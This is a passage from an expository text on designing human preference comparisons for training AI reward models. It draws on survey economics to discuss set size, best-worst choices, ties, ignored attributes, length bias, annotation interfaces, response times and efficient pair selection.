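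Five options is more than most AI feedback uses, and six tasks is half the median in health surveys. Neither number is likely to be best in general. Hess and colleagues found no general decline over as many as 16 tasks, and the most consistent format isn't necessarily the cheapest way to reach a given precision. More worryingly, willingness to pay also changed with the number of options and tasks. Noise alone would not have changed these trade-offs, so the format may affect what people appear to want.

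People also differ in how many options they can handle. In *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, Burton and Rigby (2012) let respondents choose whether to see three, four or six options at a time. About 30% chose the largest sets, and those whose early answers were least noisy were the most likely to do so. Comparing the groups would therefore make large sets seem to produce more consistent answers, when in fact more consistent people had chosen them. Researchers have to assign set size at random to measure its effect.

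The same finding suggests that a developer could start all annotators on pairs and offer rankings of larger sets to those who prove consistent. But those annotators would supply more comparisons per hour, so if their tastes differ from other annotators', their opinions would count for more in the data.

### Rankings and best-worst choices in AI feedback

In early work on language models, annotators often compared more than two responses at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI had annotators pick the best of four responses, partly to get more information from each prompt they read. For InstructGPT (2022), annotators ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt.

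A ranking of K responses can be split into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The pairs are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, and if they misread A, the mistake can affect every pair that includes A. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, the 6 pairs are equivalent to about 3.8 separate comparisons, and the 36 pairs to only about 12.

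OpenAI ran into a version of this problem. When its engineers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This keeps the same response from recurring at different points in training, but it doesn't add information.

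Best-worst choice is a cheaper alternative to a full ranking. As *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) explains, naming the best and worst of four items settles five of the six possible pairs. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown. If items appear in several sets, each can also get a score:

score = (times best − times worst) / times shown

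A response that annotators saw ten times, and picked as best six times and worst once, would score 0.5.

The biodiversity study applied the method to passages from historical surveys of animals. Two pairs of human annotators agreed moderately well on the best passage (0.56 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and somewhat better on the worst (0.62 and 0.65). The study attributes the difference to its particular texts, so it would be risky to assume that people would also agree more on the worst chatbot response than on the best.

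Pairs are common in newer feedback projects, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and the Indian-language evaluation PARIKSHA, but researchers still use sets of four. For *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) recruited 20 people through the online platform Prolific. Each person read 50 prompts with four responses apiece and picked the best and worst response to each prompt. The researchers chose this format over a full ranking to make the task simpler. Each answer settled five pairs, but they needed only the best response against the worst. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 best-worst choices, each among four sentences, to measure how intense the praise in each sentence was.

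We don't yet know whether annotators do better with four responses than with two. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned them to pairs or larger sets and then compared time, agreement and the accuracy of the resulting reward models. The evidence is indirect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. When they also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, 9% more. Most of the time evidently went on reading and weighing the answers. Further judgements about responses that annotators have already read may therefore take little extra time, which supports ranking, but a third and fourth long answer would add much more.

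*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared different numbers of responses per prompt, using simulated annotators, to find out how to build better test sets for reward models. With the total number of comparisons held fixed, test sets with more responses per prompt were better at predicting results when a reward model picks the best of several candidate responses, though the benefit shrank quickly. They were not significantly better at predicting results when the reward model was used to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The simulated annotators were equally noisy however many responses they ranked, so the experiment leaves out the main drawback of showing more responses, which is that annotators' rankings become noisier.

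### How an added option changes the choice between two others

The logit for more than two options has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B is

P(A) / P(B) = exp(s(V_A − V_B))

and C appears nowhere in it. Adding C may take choices away from both A and B, but it must take them in proportion.

Real choices break this rule easily. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives an example with the words "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of people choose "dog" and half choose "cat". If "feline" is added, half of those who chose "cat" should switch to it, while those who chose "dog" should not change. "Dog" would then have 50%, and "cat" and "feline" 25% each. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" would rise from 1 to 2, but the formula would keep it at 1 and predict a third for each word.

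Chatbot responses are prone to this problem because a model often produces several versions of the same answer. Suppose annotators see three nearly identical long responses and one short one, and half of the annotators prefer short responses. They will choose the short response half the time and each long one a sixth of the time. Because the short response is chosen three times as often as any one long response, a logit fitted to these choices predicts that it would win 75% of one-to-one comparisons against a long response, when it would actually win 50%.

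Asking for the worst response as well would fix this particular example. People who like short responses would put the short one first, and everyone else would put it last. Once the analyst split these answers into pairs, the short response would win half of its comparisons with each long one, as it should.

A second kind of violation comes from the way people compare options. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the classic 1982 experiment by Huber and colleagues on the decoy effect. Suppose clinic A is 1 km away with a two-hour wait, and clinic B is 5 km away with a 30-minute wait. The decoy, clinic C, is 6 km away with a 45-minute wait, so it is worse than B in both respects but has a shorter wait than A. Hardly anyone should choose C, yet adding it tends to make B more popular, perhaps because B is now clearly better than one of the other options.

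*DeepHalo* (2026) represents such effects by letting an option's value depend on what else is in the set. B's total value is a basic value, plus an amount for the presence of C, plus further amounts for combinations of other options. In the decoy effect, the amount for C is positive. The model is flexible, but the number of possible amounts grows quickly with the size of the set, and estimating each one requires data.

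In AI feedback, a botched version of one response could act as a decoy, making annotators more likely to choose the good version. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in human annotators. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test for AI judges that would also work with people. The test keeps responses A and B in place, swaps the third response, and checks whether the preference between A and B reverses. People sometimes reverse a close choice even when the responses stay the same, so a human version would also need a group that judged the same three responses twice.

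Showing only pairs keeps decoys off the screen, but extra responses in the data can still change which response a reward model scores highest. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses B, R, G and the other 45% rank them R, G, B. B beats R 55% of the time, but R always beats G, while B beats G only 55% of the time. If a reward model trains on equal numbers of all three pairs, R wins more of its comparisons overall and gets the highest score, even though B would score highest if G were left out of the data.

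*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced a reversal of this kind in a simulation. With two responses available, RLHF favoured the one that the majority preferred. When a third was added, RLHF gave almost all the probability to the less popular of the first two. This happened because a single score cannot represent the disagreement between people, so changing what raters see on the screen would not solve it. Developers can at least check whether their model's ranking of two responses depends on which other responses they included.

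### Refusing to choose

An opt-out makes many survey questions more realistic. In real life, someone who dislikes two expensive water schemes can pay for neither, so a survey that forces them to choose one may exaggerate demand for it. But people also use opt-outs to avoid difficult decisions.

Swait and Adamowicz cite 1992 experiments in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir made choices harder by adding options or by making the options similar but not identical. Some people responded by putting off the choice, looking for other options, or falling back on a default. In 1997, Ravi Dhar also found that people may avoid a difficult trade-off by declining to choose.

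This can bias a survey in favour of the present situation. Suppose patients can choose between two new clinics and the one they already use, and all three are equally good, so each should attract a third of the patients. If comparing the new clinics is so hard that half of the patients choose the old one, the other two get a quarter each. A logit model would then give the old clinic an advantage of ln(0.50/0.25), or 0.69 units. With the weight that Kazungu and colleagues estimated for distance, that is equivalent to more than 8 km of travel. The analyst would report a strong attachment to the old clinic, although its advantage came only from people avoiding a decision.

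Annotators can rarely fall back on a familiar option, but they too may decline to choose for different reasons. They may find both responses equally good, find both unacceptable, or lack the knowledge to judge. A single "no preference" button merges these answers, although each calls for a different reaction. Equally good responses should get similar scores. Two unacceptable responses should both get low scores, but comparing them only with each other can't show that both are bad. If the annotator lacks the knowledge to judge, the developer should ask someone else.

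### How annotators choose between near-equal responses

Wang and colleagues left a tie option out of HelpSteer2-Preference to keep annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at small differences. The instructions allowed annotators to reject both responses only for serious failures, such as two wrong answers to a question about the time in Singapore.

The results seem to support the decision. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons can pick up differences that a five-point scale misses.

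Some of that consistency may be an artefact of how they combined the verdicts. Between three and five people judged most pairs, but the researchers averaged only the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result to a whole number. If annotators saw no difference and picked "slightly better" for one side at random, three annotators would all pick the same side a quarter of the time, which would count as a preference. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three would always agree, so the procedure would always find a preference. We therefore need to compare the 45.5% figure with what chance would produce, given how many people judged each pair.

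The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter answer if the responses were otherwise tied. This rule makes choices between tied responses more consistent, but those choices don't show which response annotators like. A reward model trained on them may also learn that shorter answers are better, even though annotators used length only to break ties.

Forcing a choice did not eliminate ties. In 22% of pairs, the combined verdict rounded to zero because annotators disagreed. Wang and colleagues excluded these pairs from training after paying several people to judge each one. Some annotators wrote in their explanations that the responses were equal, although the form had no such option.

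PARIKSHA, by Watts and colleagues, let workers choose a tie when two responses were equally good or equally bad. It recorded the majority verdict of three workers, or a tie if all three gave different answers. In separate assessments, workers marked whether each response contained hallucinations (invented or false content). When both responses did, the human verdict still favoured one of them in 53% of cases, while GPT-4 picked a winner in 87% of the same pairs.

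An annotator can reasonably prefer one hallucinated answer to another. One might get a single date wrong while the other is entirely made up, or one might be more grammatical. But a reward model trained on this choice learns only that one response should score higher than the other. If the annotator chose based on fluency, training encourages the model to reward fluent falsehoods. A separate "both wrong" button would let developers exclude such pairs from the training data, or use them to train the model to give both answers low scores.

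Comparing the two projects cannot show whether a tie option improves feedback, because they used different annotators, languages and responses. A fair test would show all annotators the same pairs and give a randomly chosen half a tie button. It would be especially useful to know whether annotators without the button take longer over close pairs, as Wang and colleagues hoped, or just click on one.

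### A logit with room for ties

Bradley-Terry, the standard reward model, has no place for a "no preference" answer. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 by adding a threshold, η. People pick A only if it seems better than B by more than η, pick B only if it seems better than A by more than η, and otherwise call a tie. With d for the measured difference in value and a scale of 1, the probabilities are:

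P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − η)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + η))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

With a threshold of 0.5, for example:

| How much better A is | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 1 | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 82% | 11% | 8% |

A tie is informative because it is most likely when the two responses are close in value. In the fitted model, each tie pulls the two responses' scores closer together.

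Davidson's 1970 alternative makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains. Unlike the Rao-Kupper model, Davidson's model keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins the same as in the ordinary logit. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends it to sets of more than two options, so it could handle an annotator who can't choose between the best two of four responses.

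If an analyst discards ties, the remaining answers still give the correct difference in value under Davidson's model, but not if people use a threshold, as Rao and Kupper assumed. In the middle row of the table, A wins 77% of the decisive answers, so an ordinary logit would estimate a difference of 1.23 instead of 1. Counting each tie as half a win for each option gives 0.94, which is closer but slightly too low.

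The threshold may also vary between annotators. One person may call a tie whenever the choice takes effort, while another almost never calls one. Estimating a separate threshold for each annotator would distinguish these habits from the quality of the responses, if each person had judged enough pairs.

### Keeping or discarding ties

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, collects many ties. Its developers have counted each tie as half a win for each model, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties there are most common between evenly matched models, as the threshold model predicts. The median share of ties was 21.1% among pairs of models with a narrow margin.

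That study recalculated the margins in three ways: dropping ties, splitting them equally, and counting them all against one of the models. Under all three, telling closely matched models apart took thousands of judgements. Dropping ties gave the most optimistic result. Suppose 44 of 100 visitors prefer model A, 36 prefer model B and 20 call a tie. Among the decisive answers, A leads by 55% to 45%. Showing that this lead is real takes about 380 decisive answers, and a researcher has to collect about 475 answers to get that many.

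A developer who trains a reward model can drop ties, label them as a 50–50 preference, or fit a model in which annotators report a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. A dropped tie has no effect on the gap between the two outputs' scores, whereas a 50–50 label pushes the gap towards zero. Forcing annotators to choose replaces the tie with a nearly random choice.

Little of the evidence on these methods comes from ties recorded by people. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties, but without a dataset of ties recorded by human annotators. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with labelling them 50–50, for models that predict what happens next in simple puzzle games. A program generated the preferences by measuring each prediction's error, and recorded a tie when the errors were identical. The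 differences between the methods were small, mostly within the margin of error, and favoured different methods in different games. Human ties are less exact, since two responses that an annotator calls equal may still differ in quality.

Other studies got poor results when they trained language models on near-equal pairs as though one response had clearly won. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) sorted pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores and used Direct Preference Optimization to train separate models on 5,000 pairs from each group. The models trained on close pairs did worse. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also got poor results from close pairs, although none of its models ended up worse than before training.

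Many developers respond by discarding close pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* argues against this and proposes training on the easier pairs first. It cites research in which removing difficult pairs made models less trustworthy. Both studies defined closeness by scores, not by asking annotators whether they had a preference, so a tie button might identify a different set of pairs.

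## How much each comparison asks people to read and weigh

An annotator who compares only two responses may still have a lot to weigh. One response might be shorter and friendlier, while the other includes more information but gets a date wrong. When weighing everything takes too much effort, people ignore some of the differences, decide by a single cue, or skim and misread. Survey economists have found that people answer more consistently when the options differ in fewer ways. It is less clear how to apply this finding to free text, where nobody controls how the responses differ.

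### Ignored attributes

Economists use the term attribute non-attendance for choosing without considering one or more of the attributes. Someone who ignores an attribute acts as though its weight were zero. A model with one set of weights for everyone averages those zeros with other people's weights, so the estimated weight is too low.

In the Kenyan clinic survey, the weights implied that a reliable drug supply was worth about 19 km of travel. If those weights are right but a third of members ignore distance, the estimated weight for distance falls by roughly a third, and the drug supply seems to be worth about 29 km. If a third ignore drugs instead, it seems to be worth about 13 km. Non-attendance distorts this ratio because it shrinks only one of the two weights, whereas evenly spread noise would shrink both by the same proportion and cancel out.

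*Attribute Non-attendance in Choice Experiments* describes the same pattern for prices. Surveys overstate willingness to pay when people ignore the cost, and understate it when they ignore the benefit. But *Accounting for Attribute Non-Attendance in Three Previously-Published Choice Studies of Coastal Resources* found that allowing for non-attendance moved the estimates in no consistent direction. Where it helped, it mainly made the estimates more precise.

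It is also hard to tell whether someone ignored an attribute or didn't care much about it. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, asked 404 health workers to choose between jobs with six attributes. In one model, workers either ignored an attribute or gave it the same weight as everyone else who considered it. By this model's estimates, all 202 community health workers ignored salary and 83% ignored workload. When the researchers let the weights vary between people, the estimated share ignoring salary dropped to zero and the share ignoring workload to 68%. The simpler model had apparently classified workers with weak preferences about an attribute as ignoring it.

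In the same survey, the community health workers seemed to prefer a salary 20% below average to an average one. Arora and colleagues suspect that people saw "20%" and assumed it meant 20% above. Misreading an attribute this way is worse than ignoring it, because it can give the attribute's weight the wrong sign.

Eye tracking measures attention more directly. Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, recorded where 32 people looked as they chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary one and neither. The tasks had three to eight attributes. In the two tasks with three attributes, 100% and 88% of participants looked at every attribute for at least one medicine, compared with 53% and 50% in the two tasks with eight.

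Half the participants started with the simplest tasks and half with the most complicated, so fatigue cannot easily explain the drop. The layout may have contributed, since product labels appeared only in tasks with five or more attributes. People missed an average of only 0.45 attributes per task, but price was often among the attributes they missed. *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* (2018) reports that people also ignored single attributes in two larger American experiments, with 109 and 117 participants.

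More attributes don't necessarily make answers noisier. Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, gave British respondents surveys with different numbers of attributes, options and tasks. Some of the more complex surveys produced a higher scale, meaning less random answers, and the researchers concluded that people cope adequately. This is compatible with the eye-tracking results, because someone who looks only at the price will answer consistently.

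### Making options differ in fewer ways

Level overlap means giving the options in a task the same level on some attributes, so people have fewer differences to compare. If two clinics have the same waiting time and staff, a patient can concentrate on distance and drugs. Overlap also works against single-cue shortcuts, because someone who always decides by waiting time has to use something else when the waiting times are equal.

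Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) tested this in a randomised experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults, reported in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*. Each task described two health states by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, each with five levels of severity. Respondents had 21 tasks in random order. In three of the five survey versions, the two health states always matched on three attributes. Some versions also used colour, either darker shades of purple for worse health or a highlight on the attributes that differed.

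| Level overlap | Presentation | Dropped out during the tasks | Scale, relative to the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Plain | 13.7% | 1.00 |
| No | Shades of purple | 9.8% | 1.01 |
| Yes | Plain | 9.6% | 1.33 |
| Yes | Differences highlighted | 8.2% | 1.64 |
| Yes | Shades of purple | 7.3% | 1.67 |

Colour alone kept more people in the survey but didn't make their choices more consistent. Overlap did both, and adding colour to it roughly doubled the gain in consistency. People were noticeably less consistent in the first three tasks than in later ones, but this warm-up effect disappeared with overlap. People showed no fatigue in any version, though a few background questions after the seventh and fourteenth tasks may have worked as breaks.

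*Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, a companion paper by Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, reports how many attributes people considered in an experiment with the same five-arm design. The average was two out of five in the plain version, three with either overlap or colour, and four with both. Dropout rates were 14%, 10% and 8% respectively. The attention figures are estimated from people's choices, but the model lets weights vary between people, the safeguard that mattered so much in Ethiopia.

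A task provides no information about an attribute on which the options match, and in this experiment each attribute differed in only about two tasks out of five. When options are nearly equal in value, the information about a weight grows with the square of the scale, so the scale has to rise by about 58% to make up for the loss. Overlap alone raised it by only 33%, while overlap with colour raised it by slightly more than 58%. By this rough calculation, the combination loses no precision per task, and more people finish the survey. Jonker and colleagues suspect that less overlap would strike a better balance.

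The changes also affected people's apparent preferences. Overlap reduced the extra weight people gave to the first and last attributes on the list, which looks like an improvement. Highlighting led people to give less weight to moderate health problems and more to severe ones, which is less clearly an improvement. An interface that directs attention can therefore introduce bias as well as reduce noise.

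Another way to simplify tasks is to leave attributes out. The protocol for *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* has 14 attributes but shows only four in each task. Respondents have less to read than with overlap, but they have to assume the treatments are alike in every way the task doesn't mention.

Respondents in the Dutch experiment agreed slightly more that they could easily spot the differences when the options overlapped (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0). In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, the economist Trudy Ann Cameron found that how hard a choice feels to someone depends jointly on how complicated the options are, how close in value they are to that person, and how much mental effort the person can spare. Duquette, Cameron and DeShazo (2009), in *Subjective Choice Difficulty as a Context Effect in Stated Preference Surveys*,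 therefore modelled difficulty ratings with simultaneous equations. A pair of options that is easy for someone with firm preferences can be hard for someone without them.

### What stands in for an attribute in free text

A survey gives each attribute a label and its own row in a table, but annotators have to find the attributes of a chatbot response themselves, and some are much easier to find than others. They can see at a glance that a response is long or has bullet points, and they can recognize a confident tone after a sentence or two, but checking whether a date is right may take several minutes.

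If annotators skip whatever takes the most effort to check, accuracy will suffer most. The arithmetic is the same as for the Kenyan clinics. If a third of annotators never check facts, the reward model will undervalue accuracy by roughly a third relative to the things they all notice. Annotators may also substitute an easy cue for a difficult one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that people may be more likely to believe a claim stated confidently, and that complex language may make the writer seem knowledgeable.

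The evidence about length is stronger. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. They produced three versions of each piece by instructing the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth. When comparing two versions, the lawyers preferred the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. That version was also longer in 99.3% of pairs.

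To separate length from quality, the researchers generated new "good" and "intermediate" versions that were longer than the "excellent" ones. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their comparisons with the lengths reversed. The share of comparisons in which they preferred the "excellent" version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If only the length of the responses changed, these shares imply that being longer added about 0.56 to the logit, and being written to the higher standard added only about 0.30. By comparison, the gap between positions in HelpSteer2-Preference implied a constant of about 0.10. The estimate is uncertain because, with only 12 lawyers, the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 41 percentage points. The new versions may have been better as well as longer, since a longer legal memo can cover more exceptions. The lawyers clearly weren't choosing on length alone, or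 they would have picked the response written to the higher standard nearly every time in the original study.

Swapping the sides on which responses appear helps with position bias but not length bias, because a response is the same length on either side. A developer could compare responses of similar length, or add a term for length to the statistical model and subtract its effect. But where longer responses are more thorough, subtracting the whole effect would penalise them for being thorough.

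### Splitting responses into claims

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tried to make the content of responses as easy to see as their length. In their interface, GPT-4 breaks each response into short claims, each containing one piece of information. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface prints the less relevant ones in lighter grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses, and each line is labelled with a keyword for what the claims have in common. Annotators can still read the full text.

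The researchers recruited 160 people through Prolific. Each person judged five pairs with DxHF and five with an ordinary interface. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the preferences in HH-RLHF, a public dataset collected by Anthropic. DxHF raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3%, and comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer. Among the 138 participants who expressed some uncertainty, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points.

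The extra 18 seconds per comparison could reduce the total time needed. If all pairs were equally hard, it would take about 68 answers at 61.6% to show which response is better, using the earlier 95% margin, and about 32 at 66.3%. The slower method would then take less time overall whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than about 17 seconds, and Du's annotators needed 45.

However, the study used only ten different pairs. A gain of 47 points on one of them and none on the other nine would produce the same average, so it is hard to say how well the result would hold for new pairs. The labels in HH-RLHF are also other people's preferences, so agreeing with them more often doesn't prove that people judged better. The researchers also excluded pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 30 words, so the experiment doesn't show whether DxHF makes people rely less on length.

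A follow-up with 36 people tested which interface features helped. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the grey shading. Each figure comes from 108 judgements and has a margin of error of about nine points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

The interface can also do harm. One participant warned that people might study the separate claims without reading the text as a whole, and others found the extra information distracting in simple comparisons. Shi and colleagues say that DxHF is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, and that the language model that extracts the claims could introduce its own bias. If the model leaves out an important caveat, every annotator who relies on the list will miss it, so adding more of them won't correct the error.

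### Overall judgements and rubric scores

DxHF splits up the text, but people still make one overall choice. With a rubric, they instead give or deduct points for each criterion on a list. This should make each criterion harder to ignore, but the lawyers in JudgmentBench did worse with rubrics than with simple comparisons.

Each lawyer alternated between the two methods, scoring the three versions one by one on one task and comparing them in pairs on the next. Other lawyers had written the rubrics for these tasks.

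| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the version written to the higher standard | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation between the pooled ranking and the intended one | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 measures the quality of the pooled comparisons; individual lawyers were right only about two-thirds of the time. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If 17 people make independent errors and each is right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling amplifies a shared preference for longer work in the same way.

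Length may explain much of the advantage of pairwise comparisons over rubrics. Again assuming that reversing the lengths changed nothing else, Yang and colleagues estimate that lawyers would pick the excellent version 57.0% of the time if length favoured neither side. This is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the follow-up repeated only the pairwise comparisons, and rubric scores may also depend on length.

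The rubrics may also have measured the wrong things. When Yang and colleagues compared the points for individual criteria across quality levels, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Other rubrics might work better, and even these show why a response lost points, which a bare preference doesn't. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that breaking a judgement into parts improves it.

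A developer could keep the pairwise format but ask about one criterion at a time, first which response is more accurate and then which is clearer. Neither DxHF nor JudgmentBench tested this. Separate questions would at least make annotators consider accuracy, but the answers might not be independent. Yang and colleagues cite research on halo effects, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for individual criteria, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also warns that ratings of specific errors may be biased.

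### Level overlap for text

The closest equivalent of level overlap in text is comparing two nearly identical responses. A developer could take one response, correct one fact or soften the tone of a paragraph, and ask people which version they prefer. The versions would match in length, structure and most of their content, so the annotator could go straight to the difference. What the choice was about would also be clear, which is rare when two responses are written separately.

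Researchers have already used edited responses for feedback. Shi and colleagues describe work by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) in which people edited AI writing and the interface showed exactly what had changed. Readers often preferred the edited version, but this doesn't show that people judge near-identical pairs more consistently than ordinary ones. The Dutch experiment found that benefit for health states, and it is plausible but untested for AI feedback.

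Overlap should have the same drawback here as in choice experiments. A pair that differs in one fact gives the reward model information about that fact and little else, so a dataset made up entirely of such pairs would need many more pairs to cover everything people care about. A mixture seems more sensible, with edited pairs used for important qualities that annotators tend to overlook.

Highlighting the differences takes less work because it can be done with existing pairs, but it makes sense only if the responses have a lot in common. If they share almost no sentences, nearly everything would be highlighted. Shi and colleagues cite a reading study in which people understood a document better when the number of highlighted words was limited. DxHF avoids this problem by linking similar claims, but the small follow-up was too imprecise to show whether the links helped.

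A fair test would randomly assign annotators to ordinary pairs, edited pairs, or edited pairs with the changes highlighted, and repeat some pairs later to measure consistency. The researchers should also check whether the highlighting affects which response people prefer, since it changed the weights in the Dutch survey.

### Response time

Software can record how long each comparison takes without any extra work from the annotator. A slow answer may mean that the task was hard or that the annotator had no strong preference. The usual explanation comes from the drift-diffusion model, which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) calls the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience.

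In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, which reflects the difference in value, and the person decides when it reaches a threshold a in either direction. With a standard amount of noise,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The first formula is the familiar logit, with 2av as the scaled difference in value. An analyst who ignores the response times is therefore back to Bradley-Terry. The table shows what both formulas predict if people take an average of 60 seconds to decide between equally good responses.

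| Scaled difference in value | Choose the better response | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 55 seconds |
| 3 | 95% | 36 seconds |
| 5 | 99.3% | 24 seconds |
| 8 | 99.97% | 15 seconds |

Decision time adds little information when the responses are close, since a difference of 1 unit speeds people up by only five seconds. It is more useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice. It would then take thousands of choices to tell a difference of 5 units from a difference of 8, but the decision times differ clearly.

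Several recent papers learn preferences from response times as well as choices. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines the two in algorithms that learn from a series of questions, and these needed substantially less data than algorithms using choices alone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the idea to neural-network reward models, with a method designed to keep small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength, on the grounds that knowing the strength helps a model predict new choices.

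Response times could also help distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person, which look the same in pooled choices. Under the drift-diffusion model, people with firm but opposite preferences should answer quickly, and unsure people should answer slowly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* builds on this by giving each annotator their own drift rate.

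All of this assumes that the recorded time is mostly decision time, which is doubtful for long responses. An annotator who spends six minutes reading and 20 seconds deciding may look undecided compared with someone who reads two short answers in 15 seconds. Extended versions of the model include time for taking in the options, but that time would have to vary with the length of the text and the annotator's reading speed.

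A fast answer can also come from someone who hasn't read the responses. The model would then treat a careless click as a strong preference and give it more influence instead of less. In the Finnish survey of carers' lives, faster respondents were less consistent, the opposite of what we would expect if speed always meant a clear preference. Comparing each annotator's times with their own usual speed on texts of similar length would partly correct for this, but it wouldn't catch someone who rushes only the difficult pairs.

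A slow answer is not necessarily an unreliable one. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* found that people took longer over harder choices, but its measure of difficulty explained only about 1.4% of the variation in how inconsistent they were. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatolioglu and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that people's understanding of a choice, the randomness of their choices and their confidence are in general unrelated, although the three agree under certain conditions. For example, an annotator who always assumes the longer response is more accurate can be quick, consistent and confident while misjudging accuracy.

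## Choosing which pairs to ask about

A developer can generate far more pairs of responses than annotators can judge. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs, and many of them aren't worth asking about. The developer learns almost nothing from one more answer when 99% of people would pick the same response, or when the two responses are so nearly identical that people choose almost at random.

Survey economists have a standard method for choosing tasks, called efficient design, which selects the tasks that should give the most precise estimates for a given number of answers. AI researchers have recently borrowed the mathematics. In both fields, the usual version assumes that people answer hard questions as consistently as easy ones, and it can pick the wrong pairs if they don't.

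### Building an efficient design

The method has four steps:

1. List the candidate pairs.
2. Assume some preferences, taken from an earlier study or a pilot. Designers who know nothing in advance set all the weights to zero.
3. Calculate how much an answer to each pair would narrow down the true weights.
4. Search for the set of pairs that narrows them down most.

The third step uses Fisher information again, extended from one unknown number to several:

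M = Σ s² p(1 − p) Δx Δx′

Here Δx lists the differences between the two options in each attribute, and p is the probability of choosing the first option under the assumed preferences. Multiplying Δx by itself in this way gives a matrix, a square table of numbers. Its diagonal entries measure how much an answer reveals about each weight. The other entries show how easily the analyst could mistake one attribute's effect for another's. Adding up the matrices for all the pairs gives M, the information matrix of the whole design.

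Economists usually compare designs by the determinant of M. With two attributes, this is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Designs that maximise it are called D-efficient or D-optimal.

Suppose clinics differ only in drug supply (reliable or not) and distance (1 km or 5 km), and a survey has room for two questions. The table codes each difference as 1, 0 or −1 and sets the scale to 1. The last column uses the weights from the Kenyan survey.

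| The two questions | Determinant, weights assumed zero | Determinant, Kenyan weights |
|---|---|---|
| Near with drugs or far without, asked twice | 0 | 0 |
| One pair that differs only in drugs, one only in distance | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| Near with drugs or far without; far with drugs or near without | 0.250 | 0.079 |

The first design fails because the near clinic with drugs is better in both respects. People who choose it could care about drugs, distance or both, and asking again doesn't help. The third design separates the two weights, and each question provides information about both. The second design would need twice as many answers to match its precision if the assumed weights are zero, or 1.5 times as many with the Kenyan weights. (With two weights, the ratio is the square root of the ratio between the determinants.)

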